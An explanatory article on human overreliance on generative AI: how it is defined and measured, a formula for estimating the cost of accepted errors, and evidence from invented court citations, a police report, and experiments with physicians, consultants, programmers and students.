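# Overreliance on generative AI: what accepted mistakes cost, why people accept them, and how to reduce it

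## What overreliance on generative AI is

Overreliance on generative AI means accepting a wrong output from a generative AI system, or giving the system a task it should not have. Generative AI systems produce new text, images or computer code in response to a request. The best known are chatbots such as ChatGPT and assistants such as Microsoft Copilot. These run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and management study overreliance because these systems make mistakes, and the mistakes usually do damage only once a person acts on them.

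A police report from Birmingham, England, contains a plain example of overreliance. In October 2025, while preparing for a football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, West Midlands Police sent a report on the risks to the safety advisory group, the local body that advises on large public events. The force wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the United Kingdom was against West Ham United, in the group stage of the Europa Conference League, on 9 November 2023. No such match took place. An interviewee attributed the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, according to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of constabulary to the Home Secretary. The chief constable had repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force used AI, but later conceded in a letter to MPs that it had (Computing,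 *West Midlands police admit AI error*).

Computing linked the error to the decision to bar Maccabi's supporters from the match, but the dates fit that account only loosely. The advisory group settled on the ban on 16 October, after an oral briefing that did not mention the nonexistent match. The written report came on 24 October, when the group meant to reconsider the ban. Cooke still thought the commanders would have had the inaccuracies in mind when they recommended it. Whatever the effect on the decision, somebody passed on a sentence that named an opponent, a competition and a date without checking it against a fixture list, which would have exposed the mistake. MPs on the Home Affairs Committee found that the force had failed to do "even basic due diligence" on key information, LBC reported.

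### Reliance, trust and the four possible results

Liao, in *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, a 2025 talk on lessons from human-computer interaction, defines reliance as choosing to adopt an AI output, an action that an onlooker can observe. Trust is an attitude, which Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define as the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Trust often leads to reliance, but either can occur without the other. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. People also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*. An employee who doubts a chatbot's answer but pastes it into a report five minutes before the deadline has still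 relied on it.

Crossing the user's choice with the quality of the output gives four possible results:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Output is wrong** | Overreliance | Appropriate reliance (on oneself) |

Liao calls the bottom right cell "appropriate non-reliance", while *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a Microsoft research review by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, uses "correct self-reliance". The phantom football match belongs in the bottom left cell.

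Real cases can be hard to classify as overreliance, because an observer has to know both what the output was and what the user did with it. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* covers a case doctors described in 2025, in which a 60-year-old man replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months and arrived in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations, symptoms of bromide poisoning. BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity* notes that the doctors could not verify his exchange with the chatbot, so it is unclear whether he followed a wrong answer or misread a defensible one.

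The table also leaves out delegation. Under the definition that Ibrahim and colleagues use, a person overrelies by adopting a wrong output or by delegating to a system when delegation is undesirable. A lawyer in a New York trademark case did both. He put a brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it did not exist, according to National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). The judge held that, even on the lawyer's own account, he would have broken the court's rules by submitting cases without reading them. On that reasoning, the delegation would have been wrong even if every citation had been real.

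### From misuse of automation to language models

Overreliance on automation is decades older than chatbots. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. They also describe the opposite failure, in which paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

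In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have helped "disuse". Misuse can lead people to monitor a system poorly or make bad decisions. Disuse, they wrote, is commonly caused by false alarms. Designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When the danger is very rare, most alarms will be false even if the detector is good, and operators eventually ignore them. Parasuraman and Riley used "abuse" to describe designers and managers automating a task without regard for the effects on the people who work with the machine. Abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so whoever installed the system may be partly responsible for a user's overreliance.

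Psychologists then studied automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system's advice instead of checking for oneself. In work with professional pilots in the 1990s, Mosier and Skitka distinguished two kinds of error, according to a summary on the Longterm Wiki. A pilot makes an omission error by missing a problem because the automation gave no alert, and a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies the idea to AI systems, where the consequences range from false legal accusations to deaths.

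Research on AI has mostly dealt with errors of commission, and Ibrahim and colleagues observe that writers often describe overreliance in those terms. Errors of omission matter at least as much for generated text. A contract summary that leaves out the penalty clause may contain no false sentences, but a reader who signs because of it has still relied on a bad output. Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI*, a guidance page for people who build AI products, covers incomplete outputs as well as incorrect ones.

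Researchers ran many laboratory experiments on overreliance in the period between autopilots and chatbots, especially around 2020. Most of the experiments used classifiers, systems that assign each case one label from a fixed set, such as "likely to repay" or "likely to default". Participants saw the label and accepted or rejected it, and the experimenter, who knew the right answer, marked their decision as right or wrong.

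### Judging reliance by outcome or by strategy

After those experiments, "appropriate reliance" had two meanings, which Fok and Weld (2023) distinguished in *In Search of Verifiability*. Under the outcome standard, reliance is appropriate when a person accepts a correct output or rejects an incorrect one. Under the strategy standard, it is appropriate when a person accepts the AI's answer if the AI is expected to do better than they would, and rejects it otherwise.

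They illustrate the difference with a person who has been right 60% of the time at some task and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure about a case and accepts the AI's answer, which happens to be wrong. This is overreliance if judged by the outcome, but the person did the right thing if judged by strategy. Over 100,000 such cases, the person alone would make about 40,000 mistakes and the AI about one. Unless something about that one case revealed the error, any reason to reject the AI's answer would have applied equally to the other 99,999.

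Fok and Weld find two faults in the outcome standard. It can be applied only after the result is known, so a patient who saw the best doctor in the world and had bad luck would count as having relied inappropriately. It can also lead to different judgments of identical decisions. If a bank officer follows an AI's recommendation to approve two identical loan applications, and one borrower repays while the other defaults, the officer would count as having relied appropriately on the first loan and inappropriately on the second.

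A high score by outcome does not guarantee good results either. In another of their examples, an AI sorts images into 1,000 classes and is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let users tell perfectly when it is right. Avery and Blake, who are 80% and 50% accurate alone, both accept the AI's right answers and work out the remaining 90% themselves. By outcome, both rely almost perfectly, because rejecting a wrong output counts as appropriate even when the user replaces it with another wrong answer. Yet Avery's expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8, or 82%, while Blake's is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 55%.

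Researchers still use the outcome standard, and a recent experiment shows how it can mislead. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was right on 75% of trials. Participants' decisions were appropriate 61.8% of the time when they saw only an overall recommendation, and 66.9% of the time when they also saw separate advice for each type of input and written explanations. The score rose because participants agreed more often with an AI that was usually right, not because they had become better at telling good advice from bad. Someone who accepted every recommendation without reading it would have scored 75%, more than participants scored in any condition.

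The strategy standard avoids these problems but raises the harder question of what the user's expectation should rest on. A user who knows only the AI's track record must either always defer or never defer, so the pair will never do better than the more accurate of the two alone. Knowledge of the particular case helps. For example, experienced photographers override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know it errs there. Knowing which errors the AI tends to make also helps. A user who knows that a system almost never gives a false "yes" can accept each "yes" and check only the "no" answers. All of this depends on users judging their own accuracy and the AI's reasonably well, and Fok and Weld concede that performance may fall when those estimates are poor.

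They recommend either using the strategy standard or dropping the term "appropriate reliance" and measuring how well the person and the AI perform together. The strategy standard seems fairer for judging a person's conduct, so a manager deciding whether a nurse acted carelessly should use it. But it does not measure damage. A hospital that wants to know how many wrong doses reached patients has to count by outcome, however sensible each nurse's decision was. In the Birmingham case, the standards lead to the same judgment, because the sentence was false and anyone with a fixture list could have expected to do better than a Copilot search.

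The distinction will remain as AI improves. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that as systems become more capable, their remaining errors become harder to detect because the outputs around them are so convincing. If so, a growing share of accepted mistakes will have been reasonable to accept.

### How generated output differs from a label

Both standards were developed for systems that return a single answer, and they are harder to apply to a page of generated text. A single answer is right or wrong as a whole, but a generated report may have nine sound paragraphs and an invented statistic in the tenth. The user may also keep some paragraphs, rewrite others and take only an idea from the rest. Liao describes a range of responses between fully adopting an output and fully rejecting it. Ibrahim and colleagues ask whether a user who finds a model's argument persuasive but does not follow its recommendation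 has relied on the model.

Generated output also varies between attempts at the same request, which confuses users and makes checking harder. *Γυναίκα παραλίγο να χάσει τη ζωή της*, a Greek news report published by Gazzetta.gr in January 2026, describes a woman who sent ChatGPT a photograph of a plant from her garden. ChatGPT identified it as carrot foliage, and when she asked directly about poison hemlock, further answers ruled it out. She then opened a new ChatGPT window on her phone and got a warning that the plant was poisonous. The story comes from the woman's friend, a YouTuber, and nobody seems to have confirmed it, but language models are well known to vary in this way.

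Asking again in the same conversation is not a dependable check either. Passi and colleagues report that language models often apologise wrongly and change a correct answer when a user questions it. In their example, a model first gives the correct location of the Taj Mahal, then places it in Australia when asked whether it is sure. In the hemlock story, by contrast, a wrong answer stayed the same under questioning. A long, fluent draft also takes far more work to check than an autocomplete suggestion, and users often treat the fluency as a sign of accuracy.

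Finally, many requests have no agreed right answer. Liao gives the example of a cover letter written by a language model. The job seeker wants the letter to be persuasive and coherent, the employer wants it to be factual and open about how it was written, and competing applicants care whether the contest is fair. Whether the applicant relied on the model appropriately depends on whose standard for the letter one applies, and there may be no single correct way to choose.

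Passi and colleagues propose the strategy standard as the better fit for generative AI, partly because outputs can be partly right. That is more than Fok and Weld established. They object to the outcome standard because of luck and hindsight, and judging whether the AI can be expected to do better than the user still requires some notion of "better", which the cover letter lacks. The strategy standard works well for output that somebody can eventually mark right or wrong, such as a citation, a dose or a date. For advice and creative work, Ibrahim and colleagues would instead look at whether the user went on to reach their goal and whether their well-being suffered.

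These differences limit how far older findings apply to generative AI, and the main reviews cover both older and newer systems. Passi and Vorvoreanu (2022), in *Overreliance on AI*, reviewed about 60 papers from several research areas for Microsoft. The material came mostly from decision-support and recommender systems, which are older than today's chatbots, so the results are evidence about how people treat a label or a suggestion more than how they treat an essay. The 2024 review by Passi and colleagues covers about 50 papers on generative AI from computer science, human-computer interaction, management and the study of fairness and accountability in computing. Microsoft followed it with *Fostering appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Vorvoreanu, Passi and colleagues, 2025), a shorter report that turns the company's research into design goals for product teams. Ibrahim and colleagues also draw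 on cognitive science and psychology, but their paper is an argument that developers should make measuring overreliance central to their work. They acknowledge that direct evidence of harm from overreliance on language models still consists largely of isolated cases, which they attribute partly to a lack of suitable ways to measure it.

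## Estimating the harm from AI mistakes that people accept

The expected loss from accepted AI mistakes is the product of four numbers:

**expected loss = number of outputs × error rate × accepted-error rate × cost per accepted error**

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong, and the accepted-error rate is the share of those wrong outputs that users accept. In a hypothetical company, an AI assistant gives staff 1,000 answers a week. If 10% are wrong, staff receive 100 wrong answers. If they accept 80% of those, 80 mistakes enter the company's work. At $200 each, those mistakes cost $16,000 a week.

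Now suppose the company switches to a model that errs half as often. Staff find the assistant more dependable and check it less, so they accept 90% of its wrong answers instead of 80%. The weekly loss falls to $9,000, a little over half of what it was. But people also use a good assistant more. If they ask it twice as many questions, the company loses $18,000 a week, more than before the upgrade.

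| | Answers per week | Error rate | Accepted-error rate | Accepted errors | Weekly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 80 | $16,000 |
| Better model | 1,000 | 5% | 90% | 45 | $9,000 |
| Better model, double use | 2,000 | 5% | 90% | 90 | $18,000 |

The break-even point is about 1,780 answers a week ($16,000 ÷ $9 per answer). The better model may still be worth buying, because the loss per answer has dropped from $16 to $9 and the company is presumably getting more value from the extra answers. The formula omits the benefit of right answers, the cost of adding checks and any gradual loss of skill among the staff.

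The formula follows a standard way of defining risk, which combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) adapts a definition of this kind from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Here, the probability that an answer contains an error that the user accepts is the error rate times the accepted-error rate, or 8% with the original model and 4.5% with the better one.

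The $200 is an average, and individual losses can vary widely. If 79 of the 80 accepted errors cost $50 each and the last one costs $12,050, the total is still $16,000. A company that could not absorb a rare large loss needs to consider it separately.

The average cost per error must also be based on the errors that staff accept, which may differ from the errors the model makes. Suppose that 90 of the 100 wrong answers would cost $100 each and the other 10 would cost $1,100 each. If staff accept 70 of the cheap errors and all 10 of the expensive ones, they lose $18,000. If they accept 75 cheap errors and 5 expensive ones, they lose $13,000, even though the accepted-error rate is still 80%. When a tool handles both trivial and serious questions, it is safer to estimate the loss for each kind and add the results.

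### Invented citations in court filings

The best-documented evidence of harm from accepted AI errors comes from courts, because judges record what happened and how they responded. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin, lists decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material invented by generative AI, along with some in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed. Most involve citations of nonexistent cases. Charlotin had identified 2,334 decisions by late November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

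Charlotin's quarterly counts have begun to fall. He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth by the time of Robert's article. He largely credits better models and tools, and he does not consider the total very high. But part of the decline may disappear as he finds older decisions. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, recorded a total of 2,184 on 12 October. The total then grew by 150, but only 117 cases came from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions must have been decisions from earlier quarters.

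The fall also follows a steep rise. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, compared with 526 in all of 2025. In Canada, a separate database shows no decline. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports 8 decisions in 2024, 104 in 2025 and 146 between January and late September 2026.

Financial penalties are usually small. Vaquill AI counted 587 American entries involving a lawyer and found a dollar figure above $1 in 158 of them. The median figure was $3,000 and the largest $110,204.38. Nearly three quarters of the entries have no such figure, so Charlotin recorded no payment by the typical lawyer in the database. Courts imposed a professional sanction in 116 of the 587. In Canada, where 83% of the decisions concern people representing themselves, Droit-inc reports that 42% ended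 in a warning, 35% in no recorded sanction and 23% in a severe one.

The amounts are also a poor measure of harm. A Los Angeles judge ordered a lawyer for the insurer State Farm to pay $999.99, one cent below the amount that would have required notice to the State Bar of California (Capriel, 2026, *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*). In a Colorado case that Charlotin lists at $28,000, the fine was $3,000 and the rest was costs.

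A law firm that counts only its own fines will understate the harm from fake citations, because other people often bear the larger loss. In the New York trademark case in which 14 of 60 cited cases did not exist, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost without a decision on the merits. The judge later awarded $38,877.59 in fees and costs against the lawyer, National Law Review reports. Another New York judge, Linda Kevins, warned that invented citations waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may damage the reputation of judges named as authors of bogus opinions. However, assuming that every fake citation loses a case would overstate the harm, since some lawyers still win because they were right on the merits, Charlotin said in AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

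The cost of an accepted error also depends partly on how the lawyer responds once it is discovered. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem widely known, two lawyers cited at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court and opposing counsel challenged them, they submitted purported copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty and stressed their failure to correct the record promptly. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court imposed a $2,500 penalty and wrote that it would probably have been lighter if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

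Later readers do not reliably catch these errors. In *Dec v. Mullin*, a lawyer cited two nonexistent cases that he said he had copied from someone else's brief, and opposing counsel missed them too. Greenberg Traurig's *Seventh Circuit Addresses Counsel’s Obligations When AI‑Generated Hallucinations Appear* (2026) notes that the judges criticised both sides but did no more than admonish the lawyer who filed the brief. If his account was right, the false citations were accepted in more than one brief, and an estimate that counted only the first acceptance would understate the harm.

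LawDistrict, an online legal forms company, classified 3,609 errors in filings and found that 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations, Legal Reader reports. Courts probably miss more of the misrepresented cases, because catching one requires reading the opinion rather than just checking that the case exists. The true share of misrepresented cases may well be higher than 26%.

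### Public bodies and consultancies

Prosecutors and judges have made the same mistake as other lawyers. An acting senior prosecutor for the Crown Prosecution Service in England cited an imaginary precedent, and two High Court judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer produced during an internet search, according to a report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026). Someone also appears to have mistaken an AI answer for a search result in the case of West Midlands Police's nonexistent football match.

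When a judge accepts an AI error, the error can end up in an order that binds people. In Mississippi, a law clerk used a generative AI tool in preparing a temporary restraining order against a state law on the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion. The order cited a nonexistent appellate decision, made-up passages of legislation and declarations attributed to fictitious people. The district court called the errors clerical and said they had not affected its core reasoning. In October 2026 the appeals court disagreed, vacated a preliminary injunction and ordered the case reassigned to another judge, according to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026). The parties will have to argue the matter again, which will cost far more than the median fine.

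An AI error that a consultancy accepts can reach a government in a report with an expert's name on it. In October 2025 the Associated Press reported that Deloitte would refund the Australian government part of the roughly A$440,000 it had paid for a report on the welfare system. Deloitte had used a generative AI model in preparing the report, which contained references to nonexistent academic work and an invented quotation from a court judgment. The department said that the recommendations stood. The client could put a price on this error, which is rare for a public body. A false premise in a policy paper may influence a decision without anyone being able to measure how much.

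### Why incident counts cannot give a rate

Such cases do not readily yield an estimate of how often people overrely on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues made the broadest attempt to count them. They had three language models classify 1,339 entries from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models agreed, which gave 147 incidents, or 11%. These incidents involve all kinds of AI, not only language models. They are charted from 2015 to 2025, and the annual number has risen as more organisations have adopted AI.

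To check the labels, one of the researchers classified 100 of the incidents without seeing the models' votes, and agreed with the models on 78. The researchers write that the models had labelled 50 of these 100 incidents as overreliance, but in their results table the share is 37%. The reported accuracy and agreement scores fit 37%, not 50%.

Either way, 147 could be far from the true number. According to the table, the researcher confirmed 26 of 37 positive labels and found overreliance in 11 of the 63 incidents with negative labels. If those proportions held throughout the database, about 103 of the 147 would be correct, but the models would have missed around 208 others, for a total of about 311, or 23% of all incidents. This estimate is rough and relies on one person's judgments, and Ibrahim and colleagues present the labels as suitable only for describing trends.

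Perfect labels would still not produce a rate. The number of reported incidents depends on the first three terms of the loss formula and on the share of accepted errors that somebody reports:

**reported incidents = number of outputs × error rate × accepted-error rate × share of accepted errors reported**

The company in the example has 80 accepted errors a week, or 4,160 a year. If one in 1,000 becomes public, about four will appear in a database. With the better model and unchanged use, accepted errors fall to 2,340 a year. If reporters have meanwhile become twice as interested in AI mistakes, so that two in 1,000 become public, nearly five will appear. The database count rises although the number of accepted errors has almost halved.

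Charlotin's figures have the same limitation. A filing enters his database only if someone notices the fabrication, a court discusses it more than in passing, and he learns of the decision. Nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings went unchallenged or how many contained no errors. The recent decline could mean that models invent fewer cases, as he thinks, but it could also mean that more lawyers have begun to check or that judges have stopped remarking on fake citations. Incident collections show what can go wrong and how much harm it may do, but estimating the accepted-error rate requires studies in which researchers know how many wrong outputs people saw.

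### Doctors and patients

Researchers can control the number of wrong outputs by planting them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues randomly divided 44 physicians in Pakistan into two equal groups. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations for one group and left the other group's unaltered.

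The physicians with unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of the first group's cases and 76.1% of the second group's. Viewing the advice was optional, and about 70% of each group viewed it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

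These averages cover all six cases, including the three in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole 14.4-point gap in leading diagnoses came from the other three, where the gap would be about 29 points. The second group would then have been right on roughly 62% of the flawed cases. So the planted errors reduced accuracy considerably, but the physicians probably still reached the right diagnosis in most of those cases.

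The trial had no group without AI, so it compares good advice with bad and cannot show whether physicians would do better without the tool. Other studies give mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes an earlier randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. The paper also cites recent work suggesting that the benefit may be larger when physicians have had AI training or when the model is built into a collaborative diagnostic process. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combined two studies of diagnosis and treatment decisions and found that AI assistance raised scores by 4.88 percentage points. Its prediction for a new setting ranged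 from a loss of about 32 points to a gain of 41, so a hospital could not safely assume either a gain or a loss.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar, later trial by Qazi's team with 72 physicians and the newer ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. All the physicians received the flawed recommendations, and one group also saw cues about the model's accuracy. Because both groups were exposed to the errors, comparing them tests whether the cues help but doesn't give a new estimate of the harm.

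Planted errors had a much larger effect on radiologists. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with simulated suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% for very experienced ones.

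Experience helped, but the most experienced group still got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The suggestions were categories on a fixed scale, not written explanations, so the result is evidence only about labels. A radiologist has little except the image and their own judgment to check a suggested category against, whereas a doctor who doubts a written diagnosis can compare its reasoning with the patient's notes.

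A model's own errors are more realistic than planted ones but harder to interpret. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* is a study of rare blood diseases in which physicians answered, saw a model's response and answered again. After what the researchers called a biased response, the second answers frequently stayed the same or got worse. The odds ratio was 45.9, but its confidence interval ran from about 6 to 5,868, too wide to say how strong the effect is. The outcome also combines answers that got worse, which may reflect overreliance, with answers that stayed the same, which may mean the physician rightly rejected bad advice.

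Members of the public face another difficulty, because they have to describe the problem before the model can help. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or their usual method at home, and planted no errors in the models' answers. The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right kind of care in 56.3% when given the scenarios directly. People using the models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than people using their usual method.

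Much of that failure was not overreliance. Participants often left out relevant details, and some did not follow the model's correct suggestion, which is under-reliance. For estimating harm, the study mainly shows that a model can make far more errors when answering people who do not know which symptoms matter than when answering complete, well-written questions.

### Consultants and programmers

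*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on office work. The researchers recruited 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and randomly gave some of them GPT-4. One task, chosen because the model would fail at it, asked for a business recommendation based on a spreadsheet and interview notes. Using the spreadsheet alone led to the wrong answer, but a careful reader could find the correction in the interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with between 60% and 70% of those with GPT-4, depending on whether they had also received an introduction to using it. On average, having GPT-4 lowered the chance of a right answer by 19 percentage points.

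The researchers chose the task, though they did not plant an error in the output, so the result does not estimate how often GPT-4 misleads consultants. On a second set of tasks, within the model's abilities, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more work, finished it about 25% faster and produced results that graders rated over 40% better. To judge whether the tool was a net gain, a firm would need to know how much of its work resembled each kind of task. On the first task, graders preferred the AI users' written recommendations whether or not the answer was right, so a manager who reads only the final memo could easily approve a wrong recommendation.

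Between 30% and 40% of consultants with GPT-4 ended up with a wrong answer, and some of them would have erred without it, so they probably accepted its errors at a rate well below the 80% in the running example. The physicians' rate seems to have been below 80% too, while the inexperienced radiologists and the participants in Shaw and Nave's later experiments on reasoning problems came close to it. If the company's staff accepted 35% of wrong answers instead of 80%, its weekly loss would be $7,000 instead of $16,000. Because the rates vary this much, an organisation should be reluctant to use one from another profession.

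Experiments on whether AI assistants make code less secure have had mixed results. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry et al., 2023), 47 people did programming tasks that involved security, such as encrypting a message. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on most of the tasks and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. In *Lost at C* (Sandoval et al., 2023), 58 student programmers wrote part of a C program, and having an assistant increased the rate of serious security bugs by no more than about 10%. The researchers didn't plant errors in either experiment, so the flaws came from the assistant or the programmer.

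Both experiments were small and used versions of OpenAI's Codex that are several generations old, so they provide little evidence about how secure today's generated code is. The false confidence that Perry and colleagues observed may persist with newer models, because insecure code usually runs well. A programmer who tests whether a login page works will not discover that an attacker can get past it. The harm depends on whether anyone exploits the flaw and may come months later, so any average for software will depend on a few expensive events.

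### How often current models err

The error rates in the trials with planted errors can't be used to estimate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. Qazi and colleagues made half of the recommendations wrong for one group, and Dratsch and colleagues made 12 of 40 wrong, because they needed enough errors to study. Using those figures in the formula would treat a rate the researchers chose as the model's own error rate.

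Researchers have found sizable error rates in some professional tasks. Magesh and colleagues found that legal research tools gave hallucinated answers 17% to 33% of the time, even though the tools retrieve real legal documents before they answer, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes. In medicine, Wang and colleagues found factual error rates of about 26% to 36% in clinical documentation that people wrote with AI, although its overall quality had improved.

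The two results belong in different places in the formula. The legal figure is an error rate because it describes what the tools produced. The medical figure describes documents after a person and a model had both worked on them, so multiplying it by an accepted-error rate would count the human check twice. The medical figure may also include mistakes that the clinicians made themselves.

Both figures probably overstate the errors of the newest models, because Magesh and colleagues published in 2025 and Wang and colleagues stopped searching for studies in June of that year. If Charlotin is right about why court cases are declining, citations have become more reliable since then. But an average across models would not help the company much anyway, because its assistant's error rate depends on the mix of questions. The assistant may be nearly perfect on holiday entitlements and poor on tax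 rules.

The company can estimate its own error rate by having someone who knows the subject check a random sample of real answers. The sample has to be random because complaints reveal only the errors that somebody has noticed. It also has to be fairly large. If a reviewer finds 10 wrong answers in a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from about 5% to 18%, which puts the weekly loss between $8,000 and $29,000. With 100 wrong answers in a sample of 1,000, the interval narrows to about 8% to 12%, or roughly $13,000 to $19,000 a week.

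## Checking for slower harms to skill, learning and variety

The loss formula counts the wrong answers people accept, so it excludes harm that builds up as they leave more of their work to an AI. Overreliance is a single misjudgement, such as accepting a wrong figure, while dependence is the habit of letting the AI do the work. Dependence can do damage even when every output is right. For example, a trainee whose chatbot writes all her tax memos correctly may not be learning tax law. People can also overrely without being dependent, as when a tax expert who does nearly everything himself accepts one wrong figure from an AI.

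Ibrahim and colleagues argue that overreliance and loss of skill can reinforce each other. People who stop practising a skill become worse at catching errors. The errors they miss make the AI look more reliable than it is, so they leave more work to it. If staff at the company in the running example lost enough skill over a year to accept 90% of wrong answers instead of 80%, the weekly loss would rise from $16,000 to $18,000, with the same model and number of questions.

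Heavy use is not always careless use. For *Measuring How Students Rely on Generative AI in Academic Writing* (2026), Hossain and Nawmi surveyed 382 American undergraduates and found that handing over the writing and evaluating the output critically were separate tendencies, not opposite ends of one scale. People who habitually check AI output seem to accept fewer errors. In *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2026), by Lau, Low and colleagues, people who reported stronger checking habits were better at judging whether a chatbot's claims were true. Both findings are correlational, and people who check more may also know more.

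### Learning from answers and from hints

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known evidence that AI can impair learning, a randomised experiment at a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. Some classes had only their notes and textbook. Others also had either GPT Base, a chat interface to GPT-4 much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the correct solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. Each session ended with a closed-book exam on similar problems.

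During practice, pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with GPT Tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the GPT Base group scored 17% lower than the group without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well. The 17% is relative to the average of 32.1 out of 100 for pupils without AI. GPT Base lowered scores by 5.4 points, or about 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread).

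GPT Base solved only 51% of the practice problems correctly, but its mistakes do not seem to be the main reason pupils scored lower on the exam. Most were errors of logic, which had no clear effect on how far pupils fell behind on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that pupils mainly used the tool as a crutch, and the most common message was a request for the answer. The lower scores therefore came more from dependence than from overreliance. The pupils did not notice that they had learned less, so a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm. They sat each exam in the same session as the practice, so the experiment did not test whether the gap lasted.

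Correct answers can have the same effect. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026), adults solved fraction problems online for about 15 minutes, some with help from GPT-5, which already had the solutions. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57% of them, while people who had worked alone solved 74%.

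That first comparison was flawed because the researchers excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants could stay in by having the AI solve those problems for them. In a second run of 585 people, the researchers based exclusions on an unaided pretest, and the gap shrank to six points (71% against 77%), which is the more credible estimate. AI users also skipped more of the final problems in the first run, 20% against 11%, but the difference in the second run, 10% against 7%, could be due to chance. Pay did not depend on right answers, so some people may have skipped problems because they were annoyed at losing the assistant.

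How people used the assistant seems to have mattered. In the second run, people who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The second figure was almost the same as for people without AI. This comparison is correlational because participants chose how to use the assistant, although the groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

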